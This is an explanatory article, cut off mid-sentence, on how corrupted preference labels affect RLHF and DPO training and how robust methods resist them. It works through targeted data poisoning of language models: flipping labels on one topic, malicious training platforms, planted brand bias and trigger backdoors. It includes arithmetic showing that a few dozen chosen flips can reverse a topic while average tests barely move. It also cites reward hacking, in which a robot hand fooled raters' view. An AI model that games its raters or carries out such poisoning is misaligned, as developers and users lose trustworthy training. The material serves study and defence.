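# Adversarially corrupted preference data in reinforcement learning from human feedback

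## How comparisons become a policy, and how they can be corrupted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI systems on people's judgements of their output. A person compares two outputs, such as two chatbot answers, and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and train the system to produce outputs like the ones people picked. The method suits goals that are easier to recognise than to write down, such as a helpful tone or a convincing backflip. It became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

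The method depends on the record of choices, which can be wrong because a tired rater pressed the wrong button or because someone did so deliberately to make the system misbehave. Researchers who study corrupted preference data want to know how much a given amount of bad data can change the trained system, and how a training method can limit the damage.

### From one comparison to a policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern form of the method. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and said which clip they preferred, typically within three to five seconds. The researchers stored each judgement as a triple containing the two clips and a label. If a rater declared a tie, the label was split evenly between the clips. If a rater said the clips were impossible to compare,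 the researchers left the pair out. The general term for such a clip is a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. For a language model, a trajectory is a prompt with its response.

In an invented example, a prompt asks how to keep a pot of basil alive indoors. Output A recommends a sunny windowsill and watering whenever the soil feels dry. Output B explains that basil belongs to the mint family and goes well with tomatoes. The rater labels A as better. The prompt, the two outputs and the label make up one comparison.

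*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes several ways developers get comparisons in practice. Data vendors hire annotators and deliver their work in weekly batches, often over about six weeks. Chat applications show some users two responses side by side, or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single response. In many popular public datasets, a strong language model has entirely replaced the human judge. RLHF was also once the main part of a chatbot's training, but is now one stage among several.

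To get from choices to numbers, most of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each output a hidden score r, and the gap between two scores sets the odds of the choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Under this model, raters split evenly between two outputs with equal scores. If output A's score is 2 higher than output B's, about 88% of raters choose A. These percentages depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other. When two outputs' scores differ by 2, about 12% of honest labels should favour the worse output, so a single odd label doesn't prove that anything went wrong.

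Developers do not know the hidden scores, so they fit a reward model to estimate them. This is usually a language model with an extra layer that produces a single number. The fitting procedure minimises the average over the dataset of

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose a hundred raters judge the basil pair and 88 choose A. The best-fitting gap is then ln(88/12), or 1.99. If someone reverses ten of the votes for A, the split becomes 78 to 22 and the gap shrinks to 1.27. A few false labels can have a disproportionate effect partly because a label that contradicts the current scores changes them more than one that agrees with them. At a gap of 2, each further label for A pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.12, while each label for B pushes them together with a strength of 0.88, about seven times as much.

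The next step trains the policy, the model seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. A reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y an output, π the policy and π_ref a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving. The reward model is accurate only for outputs similar to those it learned from, and the penalty keeps the policy near them. It also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

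This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The ideal policy's probability for an output is the reference model's probability multiplied by e raised to the score divided by β, then rescaled by Z(x) so that the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often and β is 0.5. After training on the clean votes, the ideal policy gives A about 54 times as often as B. With ten votes reversed, the ratio drops to about 13. With fifty reversed, the policy gives B nearly three times as often as A. Because the formula is exponential, a modest error in the reward model can change behaviour a lot when β is small. Actual training only approximates this solution. The reward model also scores many outputs that nobody compared, so a mistake in scoring answers about basil may well carry over to answers about rosemary.

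Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began by solving the formula above for the score:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible output, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the gap between two outputs for the same prompt, and in that gap the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is a loss that depends on the policy alone:

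L(π) = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_c | x)/π_ref(y_c | x)) − β log(π(y_r | x)/π_ref(y_r | x)))],

with y_c the chosen output and y_r the rejected one. It is the reward-model loss again, with a log-ratio of probabilities in place of the score. Lambert stresses that DPO therefore still fits a reward model, one implicit in the policy. It also keeps the lopsided weighting: the pairs that the policy currently orders "wrongly" move it most, whether or not their labels are true.

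According to Lambert, full reinforcement learning usually performs slightly better than DPO in controlled comparisons, but DPO is so much simpler that developers use it widely. Standard DPO is an offline method: it trains on a fixed file of preference comparisons and collects no new ones as the policy changes. An adversary who can alter that file before training starts therefore needs no further access.

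### What an adversary can change

Each part of a comparison is open to tampering, and so is the collection as a whole. On the basil example, the possibilities look like this:

| Corruption | What happens |
|---|---|
| Label flip | Both outputs stay as they were, but the label now favours B. |
| Altered output | The label still favours A, but someone has put a compliment to the reader at the start of A. |
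| Injection | Someone adds a new comparison about watering mint, in which the preferred output praises one brand of plant food. |
| Omission | Someone deletes the comparison, and others in which practical advice won. |
| Combination | Someone adds the compliment to B and flips the label as well. |

Flipping a label gives an attacker less freedom than altering an output. Theorists usually represent each trajectory by a vector of numbers, called features, and treat its score as a weighted sum of them. The learner then uses only the difference between A's features and B's, together with the label. Flipping the label only makes that difference count in the opposite direction, while altering an output can change the difference's direction and length. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) allows the attacker to do either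 or both.

An altered output can also do harm even when the rater labels the comparison honestly. In the second row of the table, still only A answers the question, so any sensible rater would choose it. But A now also contains the compliment, and the reward model may learn to reward compliments as well as answers.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) point out in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that an attacker who can only flip labels is limited to the comparisons already in the dataset, while one who can inject data can create new pairs to suit the attack. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) assume that, for any prompt and response, the attacker can find a second response that produces whatever feature difference the attack requires. This assumption seems generous for real text, but it keeps the mathematics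 simple.

Omitting comparisons leaves the least evidence, because every remaining record is genuine. It also looks like routine data cleaning. Christiano and colleagues dropped the pairs that raters could not compare, and Lambert expects buyers to discard a larger share of a vendor's early batches for poor quality. Anyone who controls such a filter can bias a dataset without adding false labels.

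### Five questions about the adversary

A claim that a training method is robust or vulnerable means little without a threat model, a description of what the adversary can do and wants to do. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by when they occur in a system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For preference data, a threat model specifies who the adversary is, what they can see, what they can change and how much of it, and what they want to achieve.

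Who could corrupt the comparisons depends on how the developer obtains them. An annotator controls their own labels and sometimes the prompts. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raters in one well-known project could talk to the model about anything, so a malicious rater could have supplied both. A labelling firm handles the work of all its annotators. The publisher of a public dataset can affect every developer who reuses it, and Rafailov and colleagues note that developers prefer reusing such datasets to gathering their own. An end user contributes whatever feedback the application collects.

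The training software is a less obvious possible source of corruption. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) considers a platform that receives a customer's honest dataset, finds the comparisons on a chosen topic and flips their labels before training begins. Many developers depend on RLHF training software, and one open-source library had passed eight million downloads when the paper was written.

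Adversaries' knowledge varies just as widely. A chatbot user sees their own conversations, while a training platform sees the whole dataset and runs the learning algorithm. Nika and colleagues give their attacker the clean data, the reference policy, the learning method and full knowledge of the environment. Entezami and Naseh object that much earlier work on attacks assumes access to the entire dataset, which real adversaries may not have. This is a fair objection to attack studies, since an attack that needs total knowledge may never happen. It has less force against studies of defence, because a guarantee that holds against an adversary with full knowledge also holds against one who knows less but has the same power to alter data.

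The table above lists what the adversary can change, which was the third question. The fourth is how much the adversary can change. Theorists mostly measure this as the fraction of comparisons that an adversary may alter, written ε, while others count flips or added pairs. Even a small fraction can include every comparison on a particular topic. If 80 comparisons in a dataset of 10,000 concern houseplants, an adversary who corrupts those 80 alters only 0.8% of the data but affects everything the model will learn from it about houseplants.

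Finally, adversaries differ in their aims. Some want to make the policy worse overall. Theorists measure this damage by the suboptimality gap, the expected true reward of a good comparison policy minus that of the learned one. Others want a particular bias, such as praise for one brand. Nika and colleagues state the most precise version of this aim, in which the attacker specifies a complete target policy and succeeds if training ends within a small distance of it. Still others want a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Ordinary quality tests should reveal general damage, but a backdoor or a bias on one topic may barely change the average score.

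### Four explanations for the same labels

Malice is only one cause of bad labels, and probably not the most common. A 2023 survey by Casper and colleagues sorts the problems of RLHF by whether they arise in the feedback, the reward model or the policy. The feedback problems include raters who don't represent the public, hold harmful opinions, poison the data, lose attention or can't see everything relevant, as well as tasks too hard for people to judge and outputs that mislead their judges. Casper and colleagues call a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could address it, and fundamental if it requires another method. They class poisoning by individual raters as tractable, and hard tasks and misleading outputs as fundamental. At the time, they thought it unclear how feasible such poisoning was, but they pointed to successful attacks on instruction tuning, a related stage of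 training, that needed very few examples.

Random error is the simplest innocent explanation. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people still make mistakes when one clip is clearly better. Under that assumption, a rater picks the worse clip at least 5% of the time, however obvious the choice.

Systematic bias pushes the same way every time, so collecting more data does not average it out. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that replaces people with simulated raters, includes both random and systematic errors. Some of its raters flip their answers with a fixed probability, and others give too much weight to the end of a clip. Lambert warns that human raters can be biased toward long answers, certain formatting and flattery. Even careful raters can be misled when they lack a good view. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which people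 judged a robot hand from flat images, and the hand learned to place itself in their line of sight to the object instead of reaching for it.

Annotators can disagree honestly without any of them making a mistake. The survey cites three studies in which annotators agreed with one another, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. Standard practice treats the disagreements as noise, which in effect adopts the majority's preference. Lambert lists as an open question whether such disagreement is noise or signal.

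A comparison has no field for the rater's reason, so all these causes can leave identical data. Go back to the hundred votes on basil, and suppose that 78 favour A:

- Raters might prefer A by a gap of 1.99, as before, with chance reversing about 13% of the labels.
- They might share a taste for short answers that takes 0.73 off A's lead.
- A fifth of them might have wanted to know what basil is, and so chosen A only 38% of the time, while the rest chose it 88% of the time.
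- An adversary might have reversed ten votes for A.

All four of these give 78 to 22 (the first three on average), and so does a fifth possibility, in which nothing went wrong and A is a little less popular than it seemed. The adversary needs fewer flips than would be needed at random, because some random flips turn votes for B into votes for A and partly undo the others.

More information can help developers separate the causes. Disagreement tends to cluster by person, which developers can see if they know who gave each label. Random errors tend not to repeat when developers ask the same rater again. Bias should follow some visible property of the outputs, such as length. Malice has no distinctive pattern, because an adversary who knows which checks the developers run can choose labels that pass for any of the other three. Developers who mistake disagreement for error discard what a fifth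 of the raters wanted, and if they mistake malice for disagreement, they train on the adversary's labels.

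## Careless annotators and random label errors

Scale AI hires contractors to make and check training data for AI developers. In 2025 Sam Blum reported in the business magazine *Inc.* that spam had flooded the company's work on Gemini, Google's language model. Landymore writes in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* that internal documents described the problem in a programme called Bulba Experts between March 2023 and April 2024. The documents used "spam" to mean gibberish, false information and reasoning generated with GPT. The programme needed specialists, but a former manager said that nobody verified contributors' degrees. Former contractors said that Scale often paid for spam because it could not catch everyone, and that some of those it caught came back using a VPN.

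A Scale spokesperson told *Inc.* that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to "detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Nobody has shown that the spam affected a model Google released. The reported examples are mostly pieces of writing, so we can infer little from them about how many preference labels were wrong. But they show how an annotator with no interest in harming a model can still produce bad data.

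Preference ratings have the same problem. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors who work on OpenAI's models and found that employers had dismissed several people for letting AI do their work. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing outputs at random or deliberately picking the worst one, but doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating prompts too. One anonymous account can't establish how common this is, but we can test the contractor's reasoning with a little algebra.

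### How random flips weaken a preference

Suppose that an honest label favours output A with probability q, and that chance then reverses each label with probability p. The final label can favour A in two ways: either an honest vote for A survives, or an honest vote for B gets reversed. Adding the two probabilities gives

observed probability = (1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = p + (1 − 2p)q.

If q is 0.80 and p is 0.2, the observed probability is 0.68. The reward model fits the log-odds of this probability, so the score gap it learns shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. With β = 0.5, the ideal policy's odds for A over B fall from 16 times the reference model's odds to about 4.5 times.

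A contractor who picks at random chooses each output about half the time. Such contractors would have to supply 40% of the labels to lower the share favoring the better output from 0.80 to 0.68. If they always picked the worse output, 15% would be enough. One bad rater among hundreds therefore does little harm if the developer spreads comparisons evenly, but could do much more if that rater handles most of the comparisons on one topic. An adversary who can choose which labels to flip may also need far fewer of them.

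Random label errors weaken strong preferences the most. With p = 0.2, the observed probability stays between 0.2 and 0.8, however clear the choice. A 55–45 preference becomes 53–47, and its score gap shrinks by about 40%. A 99–1 preference becomes roughly 79–21, and its gap shrinks by about 70%. In the second case, the policy's odds shift falls from 9,801 to about 15. This matters when a model learns what it should almost never do from near-unanimous comparisons.

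Given enough data, the reward model learns the right order as long as p is below 0.5. At 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above that the reward model learns the reverse order. Even when the reward model has the right order, the policy can favour the wrong output because it starts from the reference model. If the reference model produces the worse output, B, ten times as often as A, multiplying the odds of A over B by 16 puts A ahead, but multiplying them by 4.5 leaves B more than twice as likely.

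*Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a code change that accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while OpenAI was training a 774-million-parameter language model on the choices of outside labellers. In the Bradley-Terry model, this has the same effect as reversing every label. The labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

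Flipping the reward would usually have produced incoherent output, but the text stayed fluent because the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The penalty was part of the total reward, so its sign was presumably flipped twice and it worked normally. Anyone who read a few outputs would have spotted this failure.

### Measured losses

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the damage from label flips at controlled rates. They labelled pairs of outputs from a 770-million-parameter model using the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the truth. They then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels and trained the smaller model with DPO. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. They measured the win rate, the share of test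 prompts on which the trained model's output beat the starting model's.

When fewer than 30% of the labels were flipped, flipping another ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped with 45% of labels flipped, but at 50% the win rate fell below one half, so the trained model was worse than the one it started from.

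Sampling error probably explains part of this acceleration. To detect an 80–20 preference with the same confidence as in clean data, a developer needs about four times as many labels when 20% of them are flipped, and nearly forty times as many when 40% are. A dataset of fixed size therefore quickly becomes too small as p approaches one half.

A stronger KL penalty did not solve the problem and sometimes made results worse. This makes sense because a larger β weakens what the policy learns from both true and false labels. Filtering out low-confidence comparisons helped with some kinds of noise. The models in this study are tiny by current standards, but later experiments with somewhat larger models showed the same broad pattern.

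Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, flipped labels in HH, a set of conversations with an AI assistant, and TL;DR, a set of Reddit summaries. They used GPT-5 to judge the results. Their method, UDPO, changes the DPO loss to account for flipped labels. The table gives win rates against the starting model, in percent.

| Model and dataset | DPO, no added flips | DPO, 20% flips | DPO, 40% flips | UDPO, 40% flips |
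|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HH | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 85.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 | 77.2 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, HH | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 | 73.0 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR | 73.9 | 65.4 | 54.5 | 71.3 |

Plain DPO beat its starting model in all four settings, even with 40% of the preference labels flipped. Separate reward models were sometimes less resilient. Wang and colleagues tested them by generating 20 responses from the starting model and using the reward model to select one. With Qwen on HH at 40% flips, the selected response beat the starting model's default output only 43.9% of the time.

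UDPO works by fitting the probability of the label after a possible flip. If Δ is the score gap between the chosen and rejected outputs, then apart from a constant its loss is

−log[(1 − p)σ(Δ) + pσ(−Δ)].

With p set to 0.2, UDPO gives almost no weight to the labels that most contradict the model's current scores, which are the labels that affect standard DPO most. A label that contradicts a score gap of 5 has a weight of 0.02 in the update, compared with 0.99 under standard DPO. Other corrections require the flip rate in advance, but Wang and colleagues treat p as a setting to tune.

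UDPO's results are strong, but some of its advantage may come from limiting overfitting in general rather than from correcting for flipped labels. UDPO also beat DPO easily when the researchers added no flips, which they attribute to errors already in the data. But IPO, a variant of DPO with no flip rate in its loss, did about as well as UDPO in one of those settings, scoring 86.5% for Llama on TL;DR against UDPO's 86.3%.

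Real preference datasets contain label errors even before anyone adds more. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels in each of two datasets, TL;DR and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They then checked how often the model disagreed with those same labels. It disagreed with 25% of them in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. The researchers reversed all the labels it disagreed with and ran DPO on both the original and modified datasets. With the modified labels, the win rate rose from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR.

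The HH-RLHF gain is good evidence that reversing the labels corrected more mistakes than it introduced. The TL;DR gain is about what one would expect from chance with 4,000 test prompts. Even so, some of the reversed labels were probably honest votes for the lower-scoring output rather than mistakes.

If a quarter of a dataset's labels were wrong, adding 40% random flips would bring the total to 45%, since some flips would correct labels that were already wrong. That is close to the point where labels stop being useful, which would fit the modest wins of plain DPO in the table and the earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that training still helps at 45%.

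### Errors that follow a pattern

A 10% error rate can mean that every label has a one in ten chance of being wrong, or that every label is wrong in a tenth of the dataset. In the second case, if the model can recognise the affected group, for instance by its topic or by the length of the answers, it can learn the reverse of what people wanted there.

Some errors are fairly harmless even though their probability depends on which outputs are being compared. Gao and colleagues tested noise that fell mainly on pairs with similar scores, and found that it did no more damage than uniform flips at the same rate. Mistakes on near-ties do little harm because the two outputs are almost equally good. Errors do more harm when they correlate with a feature the model can learn.

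In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) created errors of that kind. They calculated a flip probability for each comparison from the length of its outputs, how predictable the text was to a language model, and the gap between the model's own scores. They then flipped every label whose probability exceeded a threshold, so comparisons with certain combinations of these features were always flipped. They adjusted the system to flip 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels in total.

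On the preference dataset HH_Golden, flipping 10% of labels in this way cut plain DPO's win rate from 87% to 34%. The trained model could still pick the better output in 93.5% of test pairs, but its own outputs were usually worse than the starting model's. On a second dataset, UltraFeedback, the same share of flips lowered the win rate only from 67% to 60%. Xu, Ye and colleagues attribute the drop on HH_Golden partly to the large difference in style between its chosen and rejected outputs. They did not run uniform flips for comparison, so we can't tell from their results how much of the damage came from the pattern alone.

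Their remedy, FA-DPO, uses the same kind of loss as UDPO but estimates a separate flip probability for each comparison. Training alternates between updating these estimates and updating the policy. A comparison has no influence when its estimate is one half, and above that the method trains the policy toward the output labeled as rejected. On HH_Golden, FA-DPO had a win rate of 88.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 78.6% with 40% flipped.

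This test favoured FA-DPO, because a simple formula based on text features generated the errors, and FA-DPO looked for errors with a formula of the same form. The researchers made the test harder by giving the method only length as a feature. Real annotators may make errors for reasons that no text feature captures. FA-DPO also relies on the policy learning mostly correct patterns early in training, before the method starts to overrule labels.

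Annotators can also share a bias. In the 2019 project, OpenAI found that labellers preferred summaries made of sentences copied from the original text. The company had asked them only to ensure accuracy, and copying is a safe way to be accurate. The models learned to copy, because a shared preference does not average out, even over 60,000 labels.

A bias that raters share can reverse a ranking that random label flips would preserve. Suppose output A is better than output B by a score of 0.5, so 62% of unbiased raters choose it. If B uses bullet points, and every rater likes bullet points enough to add 1 to B's score, only 38% choose A. The bias has changed the votes of about 24% of raters. If 24% of the labels had been flipped at random instead, about 56% would still have favored A.

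In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) simulated biased annotators. They signed each response in an existing dataset with a first name that signalled a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators voted with a bias toward certain names that averaged about 1 point on the score scale. Standard DPO training raised the rate at which the smaller of two models chose a female-coded name from 50% to 96%.

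Their method adds a bias parameter for each annotator to the DPO loss:

−log σ(Δ + θₖd).

Here θₖ is annotator k's bias toward a stated attribute, such as a type of name, and d is 1 if only the chosen output has the attribute, −1 if only the rejected output has it, and 0 if both or neither have it. The policy learns less from a choice that the annotator's bias already explains, and more from a choice that goes against that bias. Across two attributes and two models, this method removed between 81% and 95% of the shift that DPO had caused.

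The results were less dramatic with 227 real annotators. Standard DPO made the smaller model's answers 96 tokens longer on average, and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. It is unclear whether it should have removed more, since longer answers are sometimes better. BA-DPO also corrects only the attributes that the developer names. When the researchers declared only one of the two planted biases, the policy learned the other.

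Contractors who use the same chatbot to do their ratings would also share its biases. This would not necessarily make the trained model much worse on average. When Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4o label their datasets, DPO reached win rates of 49.2% on HH-RLHF and 59.2% on TL;DR, close to the results with the original human labels. But hiring more contractors would no longer help errors cancel out, because they would all submit the same model's ratings.

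### When to keep disagreement

Research on noisy preferences often groups different kinds of disagreement together. *RE-PO*, a training method presented in 2026, treats annotator error, inconsistent instructions, varying expertise and adversarial feedback all as label noise. These problems call for different responses. For example, clearer instructions might have fixed OpenAI's copied summaries, but reversing labels at random or adjusting for a flip rate would not have.

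Correcting for label errors can also erase a real minority preference. Suppose 80% of raters honestly prefer a short answer and 20% prefer a long one, with no mistakes. A developer who assumes a flip rate of 20% will solve 0.80 = 0.2 + 0.6q, where q is the true share who prefer the short answer, and conclude that q is 1, meaning that everyone prefers the short answer. As training continues, the learned reward gap between the two answers grows without limit, and the policy moves toward never giving the long one.

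Wang and colleagues present UDPO's tolerance of a flip rate set too high as an advantage. Their proof assumes that one output in each pair is truly preferred with probability 1, so there is no minority preference to lose. That assumption may be reasonable when the question is which of two sums is correct, but it is much less so for tone, length or how direct to be with someone who is upset.

Standard tests may miss this loss. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues used a judge that was instructed to give the ranking most humans would give. A policy that serves the majority slightly better while failing everyone else would score well on such a test. To detect the loss, a developer would have to measure satisfaction separately among people with different preferences.

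Ferrara and colleagues prove that if we know who gave each label, and annotators judge enough comparisons in common, we can work out from the votes how much more biased one annotator is than another, but not the bias that all of them share. For example, a model predicts exactly the same votes whether bullet points add nothing to an answer's quality and three annotators favour them by 0.5, 1 and 1.5, or bullet points are truly worth 1 and the annotators' biases are −0.5, 0 and 0.5.

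Collecting more votes from the same people cannot determine which version is true, so the developer has to decide how often the trained model should show the attribute. By default, BA-DPO keeps the reference model's rate, including any existing bias. A developer can set another target, such as using two groups of names equally often. Ferrara and colleagues call this choice normative and recommend involving the people it affects.

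When raters still disagree after judging the same comparison again, the developer can ask for their reasons. If they disagree about a fact, such as whether basil can survive frost, they need a reliable source, and the developer should correct the wrong labels. If they disagree because some are beginners and others are experienced gardeners, both sets of labels are right. An ordinary policy is trained without information about who gave each label, so it can only learn a single compromise between the groups. To serve both, it needs to have some information about the user or ask for it.

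## An adversary who may alter any ε-fraction of the data

Corrections for random flips or biased raters assume that errors follow a rule, such as a fixed flip rate or a shared preference for bullet points. An attacker can break any such rule, so theorists limit only the fraction of records, ε, that the attacker may change. The attacker may choose any records within that limit and change them in any way.

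Mandal and colleagues applied this idea to offline RLHF. Their attacker inspects a finished dataset of N comparisons and can arbitrarily change the labels, the trajectories' features or both in up to εN of them. If N is 10,000 and ε is 0.01, the attacker can change up to 100 comparisons. The learner must keep the suboptimality gap small, knowing ε but not which comparisons were changed.

### What the attacker gets to see

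Mandal and colleagues call this the Huber contamination model, after the statistician Peter Huber. The name usually refers to a weaker attacker, who never sees the data. In Huber's model, each record is genuine with probability 1 − ε and otherwise comes from a source the attacker controls. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) uses the term in this sense. A model in which the attacker first inspects the data is usually called strong contamination.

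Suppose 150 of a dataset's 10,000 comparisons concern houseplants and, for simplicity, all 150 compare the same two answers, A and B. Raters chose A 120 times and B 30 times. An attacker who can see the data can pick out 46 of the votes for A and flip them, which puts B ahead by 76 to 74. Each flip shifts the margin by two votes, because it takes one from A and gives one to B.

Huber's attacker cannot target the votes for A, because honest records are replaced at random. To put B ahead, this attacker has to use about 90 of the replaced records for new votes for B, enough to outnumber the votes for A. That takes an ε of about 0.9%, roughly twice as much. If Huber's attacker could only change labels, an ε of 0.46% would on average affect fewer than one of the 150 houseplant comparisons.

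A guarantee against the stronger attacker also covers Huber's, apart from small chance variations in the number of bad records, so the unusual name does not weaken the theorems. But it can mislead readers who compare results across papers. Pollatos and colleagues describe Huber's model as "a strong contamination model", so it is safer to rely on each paper's definition than on the name it uses.

### Why more data cannot remove the harm

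When labels flip at random less than half the time, a large enough dataset still reveals which output people prefer. This is no longer true when an attacker chooses which labels to flip and the number of flips grows in proportion to the dataset.

Suppose raters compare only A and B. In one world, a share 0.5 + ε/2 of honest labels favours A, and in another the share is 0.5 − ε/2. If the attacker flips an ε-fraction of the labels from A to B in the first world and leaves the second alone, the two datasets look the same. For instance, if ε is 0.05 and there are 10,000 labels, A starts with about 5,250 votes in the first world and loses 500. That leaves about 4,750, the number of honest votes A would receive in the second world.

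In the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap in the first world is

ln((0.5 + ε/2)/(0.5 − ε/2)) ≈ 2ε.

A is therefore better than B by about 2ε in the first world and worse by about 2ε in the second. A learner that gets the same data in both worlds has to choose the same policy in both. If that policy gives A with probability q, it loses 2ε(1 − q) in the first world and 2εq in the second. These losses add up to 2ε, so at least one is ε or more. No training method can guarantee a loss below ε, however many comparisons it has.

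An attacker who is active in both worlds can hide a larger difference. If the honest shares are 0.5 + ε in one world and 0.5 − ε in the other, the attacker can flip an ε-fraction of the labels in each so that both datasets split evenly, which hides a score gap of about 4ε. The unavoidable loss is still proportional to ε.

### What an average conceals

The suboptimality gap is an average over everything the policy does, so a gap of order ε can include a large loss on particular prompts. The 46 flips in the houseplant example alter only 0.46% of the data. Before the attack, A's score was higher than B's by ln(120/30), or 1.39. After it, a policy that always gives the higher-scoring answer gives B to everyone who asks about houseplants, and loses 1.39 each time.

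If houseplants make up 1.5% of users' questions, the same share as in the comparisons, the average loss over all questions is about 0.02, only four or five times ε. A policy can therefore fail completely on one topic and still satisfy a bound of order ε on the average loss. A random test sample of 500 questions would include only seven or eight about houseplants.

A policy trained with a KL penalty would change less abruptly. With β = 0.5 and a reference model that produces A and B equally often, the odds in favour of A would fall from 16:1 to roughly 1:1.

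The attack works only if the model learns about houseplants separately from everything else. Suppose instead that A answers the question and B does not, and that the outputs differ in this same way in all 10,000 comparisons. If raters choose the output that answers the question 80% of the time, the 46 flips change the overall vote from 8,000–2,000 to 7,954–2,046, and the score gap falls only from 1.39 to 1.36. A topic is most at risk when its features appear in few other comparisons, so the theorems depend heavily on how well the data cover each feature.

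### Fitting a reward model to corrupted data

Mandal and colleagues describe each step of a trajectory with d features. The true reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights θ. If x is the difference between two trajectories' features, a rater prefers the first with probability σ(θ · x). The learner must first estimate θ from the corrupted data.

When the data cover every feature well, the method first splits the comparisons at random into three parts, so that each contains roughly the same share of corrupted records. It uses the first part to estimate the covariance matrix of the feature differences, which describes how much the pairs differ along each feature and how those differences vary together. The estimator is designed to withstand outliers, because altered trajectories could badly distort an ordinary estimate.

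For example, suppose honest pairs differ by only 0.1 along some feature, and the attacker makes 1% of the pairs differ by 1. The average squared difference is then about 0.02 instead of 0.01, so the attacker's 1% contributes about as much as all the honest pairs together. A difference of 1 may be ordinary for other features, so a simple limit on the size of differences would not catch the attacker's pairs.

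The learner uses the robust covariance estimate to rescale the features in the second part of the data so that honest pairs vary by about the same amount in every direction, a step known as whitening. Honest pairs now differ by about 1 along the feature in the example, and the altered pairs by about 10. A filtering algorithm then looks for directions in which the data vary more than they should and removes the records responsible. Altered records that resemble honest ones can survive the filter, but each has only a limited effect on the fit.

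Filtering on features cannot find a flipped label attached to two ordinary outputs. For this, the method uses trimmed maximum likelihood. This works like the usual reward-model fit, but also chooses which comparisons to leave out:

maximise over θ and S: Σ log P(label n | xₙ, θ), summed over the comparisons n in S,

where S contains a (1 − ε)-fraction of the comparisons. An exact solution is hard to compute, so the learner alternates between two steps. It keeps the (1 − ε)-fraction of comparisons whose labels are most probable under the current weights, and then refits the weights to them. It stops when a round improves the total log-likelihood by less than ε². This may not find the best possible solution, but Mandal and colleagues prove that the result is good enough for their guarantee.

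Trimming works best when honest raters nearly all agree. Suppose 1,000 raters judge the same pair and 990 choose A, which gives a score gap of 4.60. An attacker flips 40 labels, so the vote becomes 950–50 and the gap falls to 2.94. Trimming 4% of the data removes 40 of the votes for B, which leaves a vote of 950–10 and brings the gap back to 4.55, close to its original value.

However, the learner cannot tell the attacker's votes from those of the ten people who honestly preferred B. If there had been no attack, trimming 4% would have removed all ten of their votes, and the estimated gap would have grown to the maximum the method allows. As with corrections for random flips, a defence that assumes more corruption than there is can erase a real minority preference.

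Trimming would not help much with the houseplants either. After 46 flips the vote is almost tied, so every houseplant label has a probability of about one half. Trimming removes the least probable labels, which would mostly be dissenting votes on pairs where raters nearly all agreed.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

If the data cover every feature well, the estimated weights are close to the true ones. The learner can treat them as the reward and pass them, with the third part of the data, to an existing reinforcement learning algorithm that tolerates corrupted trajectories. When coverage is weaker, the estimate may be far off for features that few comparisons involve, so the learner keeps a set of plausible weights, called a confidence set.

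A vector of weights belongs to the set if its average log-likelihood on the data is no more than ζ below that of the trimmed estimate, where

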